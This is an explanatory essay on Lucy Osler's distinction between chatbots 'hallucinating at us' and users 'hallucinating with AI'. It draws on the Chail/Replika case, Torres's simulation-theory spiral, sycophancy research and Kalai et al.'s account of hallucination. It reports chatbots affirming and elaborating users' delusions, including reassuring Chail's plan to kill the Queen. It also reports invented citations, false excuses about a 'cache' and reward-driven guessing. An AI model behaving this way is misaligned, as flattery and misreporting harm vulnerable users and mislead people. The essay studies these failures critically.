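# AI "hallucinating at us" and "hallucinating with AI": telling Lucy Osler's two failures apart, and why the second is harder to catch

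## The study and the words it uses

*Hallucinating with AI* (2025), by the University of Exeter philosopher Lucy Osler, is about what can go wrong when people rely on chatbots to remember, plan and make sense of their lives. In Osler's terms, an AI "hallucinates at us" when it produces a false statement that a user may take for true. We "hallucinate with AI" when a false belief, memory or self-image develops in the exchange between user and chatbot, whichever of them introduced the original error.

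The American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* is a plain example of hallucinating at us. A New York attorney used ChatGPT for legal research, and the federal judge found invented citations and quotations in the brief. Osler's main example of hallucinating with AI is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, Chail had told Sarai, a companion chatbot on the app Replika, that he was a Sith assassin (the Sith are villains in *Star Wars*) and had described his plan. Sarai's replies included "That's very wise". The delusion was Chail's own, and the replies affirmed it and added to it. Hallucinating with AI is harder to catch partly because replies like Sarai's contain much less that anyone can look up than a legal brief does.

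### A philosophical argument, in two versions

Osler's paper is a philosophical argument, and she collected no new data for it. She draws on the court record of Chail's case, press reports and imagined cases. One press report concerns Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness and talked at length with ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that our world is a digital simulation. Torres came to believe that he was trapped in an illusion. In one imagined case, a man's chatbot keeps track of his favourite places in New York and one day adds a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist.

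Deccan Herald's *AI chatbots can make people 'hallucinate', a study finds* credits the work to "scientists" and presents its argument as "findings". Such an argument can show that a category makes sense and that a known case falls under it, but not how common such cases are or whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. Psychiatrists have long observed that most people with delusions do not act on them. Osler suggests that Sarai's replies may have helped turn Chail's belief into an act, but she labels this speculative.

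Osler posted a preprint of the paper in August 2025 with the subtitle *AI Psychosis as Distributed Delusions*. *Philosophy & Technology* published the paper on 11 February 2026, according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*. By then the subtitle was *Distributed Delusions and "AI Psychosis"*, which no longer equates the two and puts the popular term in quotation marks. Osler also changed the abstract. In the preprint, she wrote that people were calling examples of her phenomenon "AI psychosis". In the journal abstract, which Neuroscience News' *When AI Becomes a Co-Author of Your Delusions* reprints, she reserves the term for "extreme examples" and no longer names Chail.

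He is still in the body of the paper, along with Torres and the invented museum, according to ScienceBlog's *When Chatbots Join the Delusion*. The journal version adds a discussion of users' complaints that ChatGPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable than its predecessor, and of OpenAI's promise to make it "warmer and friendlier". Both versions make the same central argument. The quotations from Osler below are from the preprint.

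Osler has since become more critical of the popular term "AI psychosis". In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that it lumps together conditions that psychiatrists keep apart and that may need different treatment. They think "AI-induced psychosis" is no better, because nobody has established that AI is the cause. They also doubt that the phenomenon is as new as it sounds. One of the oldest records of schizophrenia, from 1810, describes James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. They accept that "AI psychosis" has some political use, since it keeps pressure on the companies that build chatbots. The term is not a recognised diagnosis, as McGill University's *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"* points out.

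Osler's category of "hallucinating with AI" is not limited to people who are ill. It includes Chail, whom clinicians judged to be suffering from psychosis, but also someone who gives a chatbot a one-sided account of a break-up and comes away convinced that they were the wronged partner. A person reading a chat log therefore doesn't have to decide whether the user is ill before asking whether the user and chatbot have built up a false belief together.

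### What "AI hallucination" ordinarily means

In ordinary use, an AI hallucination is a false statement that a generative AI system presents as true. Researchers' definitions differ slightly. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, by Shao (2025), treats hallucinations as inaccurate outputs and as a distinct form of misinformation, because the system neither understands accuracy nor intends to deceive. *GAI hallucinations and user dependence* defines them more broadly, as plausible outputs that are "factually incorrect, fabricated, or unsupported by relevant evidence", so a true statement could count if no relevant evidence supported it.

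These errors occur because a language model builds a reply by predicting likely text, and that step does not test whether the text is true. Some are absurd, like the advice from Google's search AI to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese on. Others are easy to believe. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard produced the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first images of planets outside the solar system, which would fool most people who do not follow astronomy.

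Many scholars dislike the word "hallucination" because it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Emsley makes this complaint in the title of a 2023 article, which Osler cites, and calls the errors "fabrications and falsifications". The blogger Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, cites the psychologist William James, for whom a hallucination was a sensation as good as if a real object were there. James distinguished this from a delusion, "a false opinion about a matter of fact", and Bookbinder thinks delusion comes closer to what chatbots produce. Other critics object that the word humanises the machine or makes a plain error sound like an amusing quirk.

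The best-known rival to "hallucination" is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who is indifferent to whether it is true. Osler and Joel Krueger had already discussed that proposal in *AI gossip* (2025). Gunkel and Coghlan pointed out in 2025 that indifference to truth is also a human attitude, so "bullshit" humanises the machine about as much as "hallucination" does. They don't object to metaphor as such, and they prefer "hallucination" or "confabulation", the neurologist's term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* offers them some support from the medical side. It describes the likeness between a model's errors and a patient's symptoms as superficial, but the comparison as still worth making, because human perception and memory also depend on filling in gaps.

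Osler doesn't take a side in the paper, but in the Nautilus interview *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult*, she agrees that "hallucination" is not a helpful name for a chatbot's factual errors. Her argument does not require settling the dispute. When we hallucinate with AI, the hallucination arises in a process that includes a human being, who can perceive and believe things, so it does not belong to the machine. This adequately answers the objection that the word humanises the machine. It answers the objection about perception less well, since Chail brought Sarai a belief about who he was, and a belief is not a perception either.

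### Delusion, hallucination and Osler's loose use of both

Clinicians distinguish hallucinations from delusions. A hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, often involves both, and the clinicians who assessed Chail after his arrest found both.

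The manual defines a delusion by how a person holds a belief and does not use the word "false". Nielsen and Osler accept this definition only as a rough guide. The traditional marks of a delusion are certainty, resistance to correction and impossibility, but any one of them can be missing. They also make it hard to distinguish delusions from religious experience, superstition and conspiratorial thinking.

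Osler admits in her paper that she uses the terms "somewhat loosely". "Hallucination" is her umbrella word for many ways in which thinking and perceiving depart from reality, and she tells readers who dislike this that they can take the argument "primarily as a case for distributed delusions". A distributed delusion, in her sense, is a false belief, memory or narrative that a person and an AI system sustain together.

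That reading fits the paper better than its title does. Osler's argument about Chail concerns his belief that he was an assassin with a mission. He also had auditory hallucinations, but she does not argue that Sarai had any part in them. Her examples of false perceptions involving AI are all hypothetical. In one, a person on hallucinogenic drugs hears a knocking that is not there and asks a chatbot what to do, and none of the replies mentions that the knocking might not be real. In another, someone wearing augmented-reality glasses mistakes a technical glitch for a real object.

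"Delusion" is also used loosely. The man with the invented museum would presumably cross it off his list once a friend showed him a map. A fixed belief would persist despite the map, so no psychiatrist would call him deluded on that evidence. Osler still counts him as deluded because his false memory came out of a process of remembering that he shared with the chatbot.

### Otto's notebook

That idea of a shared process comes from distributed cognition, the view that thinking and remembering can spread across a person and the tools or people they rely on. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known illustration in 1998. Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers where it is, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological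 memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his mind. Osler does not commit herself to a claim that strong. Like some other theorists, she treats distribution as a matter of degree. Following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, she lists factors that raise the degree, including how easily the person can access the tool, how long they have used it, how much they trust it, how automatically they use it and how personal its contents are. Otto's notebook scores high on all of these, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days scores low.

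A chatbot can rank near the notebook on the scale. Many chatbots now draw on earlier conversations and fit their replies to the individual user, and the phone they run on is always to hand. Osler makes the comparison with LLM-Otto, the man with the invented museum, who has swapped the notebook for a chatbot with a memory feature (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots).

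Someone who thinks that remembering happens only inside the head will say that LLM-Otto has a false memory caused by a chatbot, and will see no need for Osler's theory of a memory spread over the two of them. Osler argues at the end of the paper that even if AI systems merely supply false information, the errors can still change how people understand themselves and what they take to be real. Anyone who only wants to sort conversations can therefore do without the theory, but they do need to follow it in looking at how a person uses a chatbot over time, as well as at what any one reply contains.

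### Sycophancy

Unlike Otto's notebook, which only holds what he wrote in it, a chatbot comments on what the user says. It tends to agree with and validate what the user says, whether or not it is right, which researchers call sycophancy. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) describe this in *Characterizing the spiral* as "validating without reality-testing".

Nielsen and Osler trace the tendency largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Raters like clear and useful answers, but they also tend to like answers that share their opinions. The ratings do not separate the two, so the adjustment strengthens both, even if nobody instructs the model to flatter.

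Commercial interest can also encourage sycophancy. Nielsen and Osler add that companies also train for answers that keep people talking, and the article from McGill University focuses mostly on this, describing chatbots that companies have nudged into being yes-men so that customers stay. Outsiders can't easily tell how much ratings and commercial interest each contribute. Ratings alone would probably produce some sycophancy, even at a company that did not care how long its customers stayed, if the raters preferred to hear that they were right.

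## Deciding which failure a conversation shows

Noticing sycophancy in a conversation isn't enough to identify which failure it contains, because a chatbot can be right or wrong whether it is flattering or blunt. Osler describes two forms of hallucinating with AI, in addition to hallucinating at us. In the first, the chatbot introduces an error into something the person habitually does with it, such as remembering. In the second, the person brings the false belief, and the chatbot affirms and elaborates on it.

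Short accounts of Osler's paper tend to leave out one of the two failures. Live Science's headline mentions only that chatbots can "amplify and reinforce our own delusions", which leaves out errors that begin with the chatbot. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the psychiatric literature, summarises Osler's subject as a process in which users take false outputs into their own perception of reality. That leaves out users who brought the error themselves. The University of Exeter's press release, *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, instead changes who hallucinates. The rest of its headline says AI "can hallucinate with us", whereas Osler's phrase is that we hallucinate with AI.

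Sorting conversations by who made the first mistake gives the wrong answer for LLM-Otto. That rule counts the chatbot's errors as hallucinating at us and the user's errors as hallucinating with AI. Someone who knew the paper only from the Live Science headline would probably use it.

### One sentence, two failures

When LLM-Otto asks his chatbot for his favourite places in New York, the reply includes the non-existent Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art. A tourist using the chatbot for the first time could ask for museums in Manhattan and get the same invented name. The chatbot makes the error in both cases. The tourist has been told something false, and will probably drop it when the museum doesn't appear on a map. But Otto relies on the chatbot to tell him what he likes and where he has been, so he seems to remember the museum and searches Manhattan for it.

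The tourist can accept or reject the chatbot's error as a statement, but for Otto the error becomes part of how he remembers. Osler uses "hallucination" for that distorted remembering, not for the chatbot's output. She also imagines the chatbot showing Otto a generated photo of himself at the museum, which might leave him with something like a sensory memory of a visit he never made. Experiments on false memory, not an imagined case, would have to show whether people really form such memories.

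A stranger can check the tourist's museum without knowing anything about the tourist. Osler's own example of an ordinary false output shows how easy such checks can be. In the preprint, a user asks whether 3,821 is a prime number and gets the answer "Yes", which the preprint treats as inaccurate. The answer is correct, because the square root of 3,821 is just under 62 and no prime number up to 61 divides it. A reader can find this mistake in a few minutes with a calculator, though it doesn't affect her argument.

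Otto's list is much harder to check because it is about Otto. In another version of the story, the chatbot's memory feature moves behind a paywall, and when Otto asks for his favourite places, he gets a list of generally popular ones. Osler adapted this from the philosopher Robert Clowes, whose "Cloud-Otto" stores his favourite places in an app until the free version replaces them with a top ten. Every place on such a list exists. The only error is that they are presented as Otto's favourites, and that can't be found by checking a map or guidebook.

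Osler does not say how much someone must rely on an AI before its false output becomes a false memory of this shared kind, and some people must fall between the tourist and Otto. In her interview with Nautilus, she seems to draw the line differently. She gives the example of a chatbot telling her that she went to Tate Modern last week, when she actually went to Tate Britain, as an error that the "hallucinating at us" picture covers. By the reasoning of her paper, someone who regularly used the chatbot to recall such visits, and came to remember the wrong gallery, would be hallucinating with it. The two statements are compatible if the interview is about the moment when the wrong name appears and the paper is about what the person remembers afterwards. Either way, the wrong name on the screen is not enough to tell which failure has occurred.

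### Four questions to ask of a conversation

Osler gives no procedure for sorting conversations. Her argument does suggest four questions, which work best in this order:

1. Who first stated the false content, the person or the chatbot?
2. Does the person habitually think or remember through this chatbot?
3. Did the replies only repeat the claim, or did they affirm it and extend it?
4. Did the person come back with more?

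When the chatbot stated the false content, the failure depends on whether the person relies on the chatbot for that kind of thinking. If they don't, the conversation shows hallucinating at us. If they do, it likely shows the first form of hallucinating with AI, and what they do next shows whether the error has taken hold, as it has when Otto goes looking for the museum.

When the false claim came from the user, the most important evidence is how the chatbot replied and whether the user came back to the subject. If a chatbot repeats a user's mistake once and the user never mentions it again, the chatbot has missed a correction, and calling that a shared delusion would be an exaggeration. If the chatbot affirms the claim and adds to it, and the user comes back with more, the conversation shows "hallucinating with AI." Habitual use makes this more likely, but the belief could also lead someone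 to start relying on a chatbot.

One chat log is often enough to show who made a claim first and how the other responded. It is harder to establish whether the person habitually keeps their memories or plans in the chatbot, because that requires reading earlier conversations or talking with the person.

The length of a conversation is a poor guide to which failure it shows. In *Speaking to No One*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) reproduce an exchange in which a user asks a chatbot to calculate a SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for the number 426819. The answer is wrong. When the user objects, the chatbot replies that it mixed up the hash with another one "in cache". Asked which hash and which cache, it attributes the error to laziness and overconfidence. None of these explanations describes anything that happened inside the system. Although the exchange runs for several turns,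 it is still a case of hallucinating at us, because the user disputes the answer and then the excuse, and no false belief develops.

The four questions give these results for five cases:

| Case | Who first stated the false content | Habitual use | What the replies did | Did the person come back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | Google's search AI | None needed | Gave the advice | No sign of it | At us |
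| LLM-Otto's "Yankee Museum" | The chatbot | Yes, for remembering | Listed it among his real favourites | He goes looking for it | With AI, first form |
| The hidden Swiss inheritance | The user | Not stated | Took it as true and gave advice | Not in Osler's version | Possible start of the second form |
| Jaswant Singh Chail | Chail | Yes, for about three weeks | Reassured him about the plan, objected to his dying | Yes, constantly | With AI, second form |
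| Eugene Torres | Torres raised the theory, ChatGPT added to it | Yes, at first for work | Affirmed and extended it | Yes | With AI, a mixture of both forms |

### The inheritance, turn by turn

In Osler's inheritance example, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to retrieve a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a vault in Switzerland. The question assumes that the inheritance exists, that the mother is hiding it and that the user has some right to it. If the story is false, the user introduced the falsehood before the chatbot replied.

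The reply treats the matter as a "difficult family situation" and suggests talking to the mother, researching the Swiss legal system and hiring a lawyer. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, since lawyers do handle inheritances and talking to one's mother is sensible whether or not she has a vault. But the reply builds on the user's claim by turning the inheritance into a problem with practical next steps. It is too early to call this a shared delusion, because the user may close the app and forget about it, in which case they have received little more than an unhelpful answer.

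Osler's example ends there. Suppose the user does talk to her mother, who says there is no inheritance, and the user then tells the chatbot that her mother is lying. If the chatbot replied with tips on dealing with relatives who hide assets, it would be treating the mother's denial as part of the concealment. On a third visit, the user might ask which Swiss banks rent vaults to foreigners. Even if every detail of the answer were accurate, it would give her a possible location for the imaginary vault.

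By this point the story contains a lying mother, a legal claim and a shortlist of banks. None of these was in the original question, and the user and the chatbot each supplied some of the additions, which makes this the second form, hallucinating with AI. On any of the three visits, the chatbot could have interrupted the process by asking how the user knew about the inheritance, though the user might not have welcomed the question.

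The phrasing of the first message probably matters. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes tests in which Yeung and colleagues gave chatbots messages from simulated users whose thoughts became increasingly delusional. The chatbots were especially prone to reinforce delusions that the messages only implied. A request for help with a hidden inheritance similarly implies a belief without stating it, while "I believe my mother is hiding money from me" states the belief, which makes it easier to discuss. Because the users were simulated, the tests are evidence about how chatbots reply, not about what a real person would go on to believe.

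The mother might really have a vault. The same replies would then be reasonable help with a real dispute, and the log might look the same. So someone has to find out whether the claim is false before any of the four questions are useful, and for a private matter like this one, that usually means looking outside the conversation.

### Chail and Torres

Chail's case is the clearest real example of a user bringing the belief. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, gives the dates. Chail told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021. He thought he had begun to believe he was a Sith Lord around April, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika only on 2 December, and three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin. On 13 December he asked whether Sarai thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai said no. On 22 December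 he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* puts the total at more than 5,000 messages, or over 200 a day between his joining and his arrest. All of this fits the second form, but one of Sarai's replies had the opposite effect. On 11 December Chail said that he would probably die, and Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he had remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and had given himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that he abandoned the plan for that reason. Nielsen and Osler cite the remarks for the reply "That's very wise", but it does not appear there. It may come from the messages that the prosecution shared with journalists.

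Torres's case is harder to classify. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes him as a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had started using ChatGPT the year before for financial spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he began discussing simulation theory with it. An internet forum thread, *AI: The psychodramas and the traumas*, reproduces an early reply that connected what Torres described with an intuition many people have, that "something about reality feels off, scripted or staged". According to Tom's Hardware, later replies cast him as a "Chosen One" like Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*.

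According to these accounts, Torres raised simulation theory and ChatGPT introduced the idea that he was special. Who first stated the false content therefore depends on which content one means. Many people discuss simulation theory without harm, and raising it does not amount to holding a false belief. This case is hallucinating with AI because Torres already relied on the chatbot, its replies extended the idea, and he kept going back. Trying to fit the case into only one form of that failure adds little. Journalists chose which replies to print, so Torres might have hinted at a special role before ChatGPT did, in a part of the log they left out.

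### Tool and conversation partner at once

Osler thinks chatbots are unusual because they do two jobs at once, which she calls their "dual function". A chatbot is a tool for thinking, like a notebook or a calendar. It is also a "quasi-Other", which means the user experiences it as something like another person in the conversation.

Chail used Sarai in both ways. He worked through his plans in the chat, as someone in an earlier decade might have done with a journal and a map of Windsor Castle. He also treated it as a companion, asking, "Do you still love me knowing that I'm an assassin?" Sarai replied, "Absolutely I do".

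People can fill both roles too. Osler mentions long-married couples, who often piece together a memory, each adding details and confirming the other's. When both have the event wrong, they can end up more confident of the mistake than either would have been alone. But a spouse was usually there and can say "no, that was the year before", whereas a chatbot relies mostly on the user's own account. Its agreement adds no independent evidence, though it can feel like confirmation from someone else. Its fluent prose also sounds well informed, and Osler thinks this combination of apparent authority and apparent companionship makes chatbots so seductive.

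None of this requires the user to mistake the chatbot for a person. Osler told Nautilus that she is much more polite to Claude than to her Google search bar, though she knows what Claude is. Whether an exchange feels social also depends on what the person is using the chatbot for. Talking about one's day often feels social, while asking for computer code may not.

Anyone reading a log can look at what the person asks for. Someone who asks for an address or a list is using the chatbot mainly as a tool, while someone who asks whether they are mad, as Chail did, wants a judgement. A reassuring answer may matter to that person in a way that an entry in a notebook would not. Knowing what a person first used a chatbot for is not enough, because Torres went from spreadsheets to questions about the nature of reality with the same product.

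### Part of the belief, or a cause of it?

A newspaper can convince a reader of something false without becoming part of the reader's mind, and a sceptic can say the same of Otto's chatbot and of Sarai.

Osler's reply draws on theorists who look at how tool and person work together. One of her examples is the actors of the Globe Theatre, who used the stage space, props and written plots of the plays to help them remember an enormous number of parts. These theorists treat the actors and their aids as one process, even though a prop is nothing like a memory in the brain, because the actors' remembering would not have been the same without the aids. Osler thinks that a person and a chatbot can form a process like this, to a greater or lesser degree.

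LLM-Otto passes this test easily because Osler designed the example to pass it. Chail's case is less clear. He had his plan for most of a year before he had Sarai, and he would still have had it if Sarai had been taken away in December. Hilliard also found that the idea of killing the Queen came before Chail's psychosis and was not a product of it. Chail's belief that he and Sarai would be together after death is a better candidate for a distributed delusion, because the belief was about Sarai and the app's replies helped to keep it going. But even that belief had older roots, since Chail told clinicians that he had heard a female voice since childhood, and he believed that the voice and the app were the same person.

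As Osler allows, the practical lesson holds without her framework. The four questions work equally well for someone who thinks that chatbots only cause beliefs. That person would ask about habitual use to find out how much the chatbot influences the user, while Osler would ask to find out how far the remembering is spread across user and chatbot. Both would usually sort a given log the same way.

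Claims about causes are not automatically safer, because causes are hard to prove. The blogger John Gruber (2025) complained about the opening claim of the *New York Times* report on Torres, that ChatGPT had "distorted" his sense of reality. He saw plenty of evidence in the article that the chatbot's answers fed Torres's delusions, but none that they caused them. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, an article on clinical risks, treats the problem as an interaction between the person, the platform and the circumstances. On that account, it is equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads someone to use a chatbot intensively, and that this use then worsens the condition.

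Nielsen and Osler doubt that chatbots often produce psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable, because so many people use chatbots that clinicians might otherwise expect to see far more cases. This is some evidence against a common effect, but a rare one could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. As Brosnahan and Lipińska point out, that figure doesn't show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first.

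A rival way of sorting cases has this difficulty. Flathers and colleagues, as summarized by Augustin and colleagues, distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis: a catalyst for new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author of harmful narratives, or the object of the delusion. Deciding between catalyst and amplifier requires knowing the person's psychiatric history and having a view about what caused what. A clinician may need to make that decision, but someone with only a chat log usually can't. Osler's distinction avoids that difficulty, but it has no separate category for delusions about the chatbot itself, such as Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app.

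### How literal is "hallucinating with"?

Osler claims that people can hallucinate with AI in a "non-metaphorical" sense. She also says that readers who dislike her loose use of "hallucination" may take the word as "playful and provocative". These remarks are hard to reconcile. Most of her cases concern beliefs and memories, so they are not literally hallucinations if a hallucination is a false perception. If the word covers any thinking detached from reality, her claim is literally true, but only because she has widened the word's meaning.

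Osler's examples of false perception don't help as much as they might. In the case of the imaginary knocking, the drug produces the sound. The chatbot's replies can add the conviction that the knocking is real, but that is a belief about a hallucination. The glitch in the augmented-reality glasses is closer to an illusion, because the glasses do display an image. The generated photo of Otto outside the Yankee Museum may be the most promising case, since it might give him a visual memory, but he would be misremembering a scene rather than seeing one.

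Osler can fairly claim that the person involved is literally mistaken. Saying "the chatbot hallucinated" compares a machine to a mind, but saying "Otto misremembers" or "Chail was deluded" does not. Sorting conversations by failure doesn't depend on calling their mistakes hallucinations.

### *Folie à deux*

*Folie à deux*, or "madness of two", is an old psychiatric name for a delusion that passes from one person to someone close to them. The French physicians Lasègue and Falret described it in 1877. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025; a version appeared in *Nature Mental Health* in 2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues compare it to what can happen between a user and a chatbot. In their account, a user states a belief and the chatbot sycophantically affirms it. The user becomes surer of it and says more about it, and those messages join the text from which the chatbot generates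 its next reply. The researchers call this "bidirectional belief amplification".

To test the idea, they ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with a certain level of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. The two exchanged messages for ten turns about a worrying event at work. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking open questions about it. They found that paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. No people took part, and some of the personas had paranoia written into them from the start. The result is evidence that this model adapts to paranoid messages in an unhelpful way but, as the researchers acknowledge, it is only weak evidence of how people react. Real chat logs are a better source for that.

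Nielsen and Osler consider the comparison with *folie à deux* "more figurative than accurate". In the classic cases, a person with psychosis (the inducer) passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic. If the chatbot is the inducer, the comparison implies that a machine is psychotic. Lasègue and Falret also distinguished the "insanity" of the inducer from the mere "absurdity" of the other person. Nielsen and Osler object that this distinction does not fit chatbots, since a chatbot is not insane and the user's condition may be much worse than absurd. They add that the latest diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate diagnosis.

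Their criticism applies more to the name than to the mechanism. Dohnány and colleagues write only that the feedback loop "resembles" a *folie à deux* in extreme cases. When they speak of a chatbot's beliefs, they mean its capacity to play the role of someone who has them. The chatbot also doesn't have to start the loop. Chail held his beliefs before he downloaded Replika, so if either party was the inducer, it was Chail. The old term is misleading mainly because it suggests that a delusion has to pass from one mind to another, when the second form involves only one mind.

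Brosnahan and Lipińska keep the term but change its meaning. They argue that the user supplies the belief and the emotional investment, while the chatbot supplies words that confirm the belief and keep the story going. On this view, the two share the outward form of a relationship, but not a belief. This describes Chail and Sarai well, but it fits LLM-Otto poorly because he can acquire his false memory without feeling anything for his chatbot. It therefore does not cover everything Osler means by hallucinating with AI.

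Their account explains why a disclaimer in a log is weak evidence that the conversation was harmless. When a chatbot denies having feelings or understanding, an attached user may conclude that someone is restricting what it can say, and carry on as before. Chail received such a denial on 18 December, when he asked whether Sarai's love was only programming and the chatbot replied, "I'm a robot through and through". The next day it said their love was real. On Christmas Eve, after he announced that he would die the following day, it said it would never let that happen, but also that they would be united in death.

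## Checking a single answer for factual error

When an AI hallucinates at us, a reader can often catch the error by checking a single reply. The false claim means the same thing outside the conversation, so the reader can check it against outside evidence without knowing who asked or why.

Osler's question about whether 3,821 is prime meets both conditions, though the preprint treats the correct answer, "Yes", as an error. None of the 18 primes up to 61 divides 3,821, and this is enough to show that it is prime, because any number above 1 that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root.

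The slip shows that calling an answer a hallucination also makes a factual claim. Anyone who accepted the label without doing the division would have replaced a true belief with a false one.

### Claim by claim

Most answers contain several claims, and some can be true while others are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title, a year (2002) and a university (Carnegie Mellon). A checker should look up each of these claims in a source that does not depend on the chatbot, such as the university's library catalogue. The university is right, but the year should be 2001 and the title is wrong. Someone who checked only the university would have missed both errors. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, each with a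 different wrong title.

Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent check. The chatbot that got the SHA-256 hash wrong answered follow-up questions with excuses that were also untrue. A web page is little better if its author copied the claim from a chatbot.

Checking a citation means confirming that the work exists, that any quoted words appear in it, and that it supports the point it is cited for. The brief in *Mata v. Avianca* failed the first check because it cited invented cases. A lawyer with access to a legal database could have discovered this by looking up each case before filing.

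A citation to a real source can also contain errors. In April 2025, Latham & Watkins, a law firm representing Anthropic, used Claude to format legal citations. Claude introduced errors that, according to Osler, came to light in court. Checking only that a cited work exists could miss such errors.

### Why models state falsehoods

Predicting likely text produces some errors even when the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. A language model can be used to classify these statements by counting each one as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model then generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies the statements. This bound is most informative when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong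 ones.

Grammar follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later training reduces such errors, but the usual way of scoring models encourages them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses scores best. If a wrong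 answer loses *L* points, a guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than "I don't know" only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

Invented citations fit the theory about rare facts less neatly. Most published works appear repeatedly in other people's writing, so few should be one-offs, yet models often make up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their 2025 analysis names both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but does not separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper's design compares obscure but real items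 with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but honest replies to the two would differ. Separating the causes matters because access to a database would help with missing knowledge, while new scoring rules would help with guessing.

Neither remedy is likely to remove the need for checks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would presumably count too. The proof is therefore compatible with Kalai and colleagues' remark that a model that always gave that reply would make no errors, though such a model would be useless.

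### Retrieval and automated checks

Retrieval-augmented generation does part of the checking before the model replies. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes how the system first finds documents in a collection such as Wikipedia or PubMed, a database of medical papers, and the model then generates its answer with those documents in its input. An automated fact-checker can instead start with a finished answer, split it into claims, and search for a passage that bears on each.

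Both methods compare a claim with a document, so they can confirm that an answer is faithful to its source but not that the source is right. The document may support the claim, contradict it, or do neither. Claims that it neither supports nor contradicts are hard for software to handle, since they may be true but come from somewhere else.

A good retrieval tool can resist some deliberate traps. In an article from McGill University, the writer asked Consensus, a search tool for scientific papers, to summarise the research on "venous vitreous adenoma", and praised it for not hallucinating in response. But even in its paid modes, Consensus reads full papers only if they are free to access or the user has linked a university library. Otherwise it uses the abstracts. Such a tool can therefore cite a real paper without having processed the page that would confirm or undermine the claim.

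Software can also look for errors without any outside source, by asking the same question more than once and comparing the answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to answer only if it knew. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At least two had to be wrong, which a reader could tell without knowing the date. All three were wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

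Kalai and colleagues tested this method in their *Nature* paper on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it gave none. The table shows the share of questions each model got right and wrong. The share wrong is the paper's accuracy score minus its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

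| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
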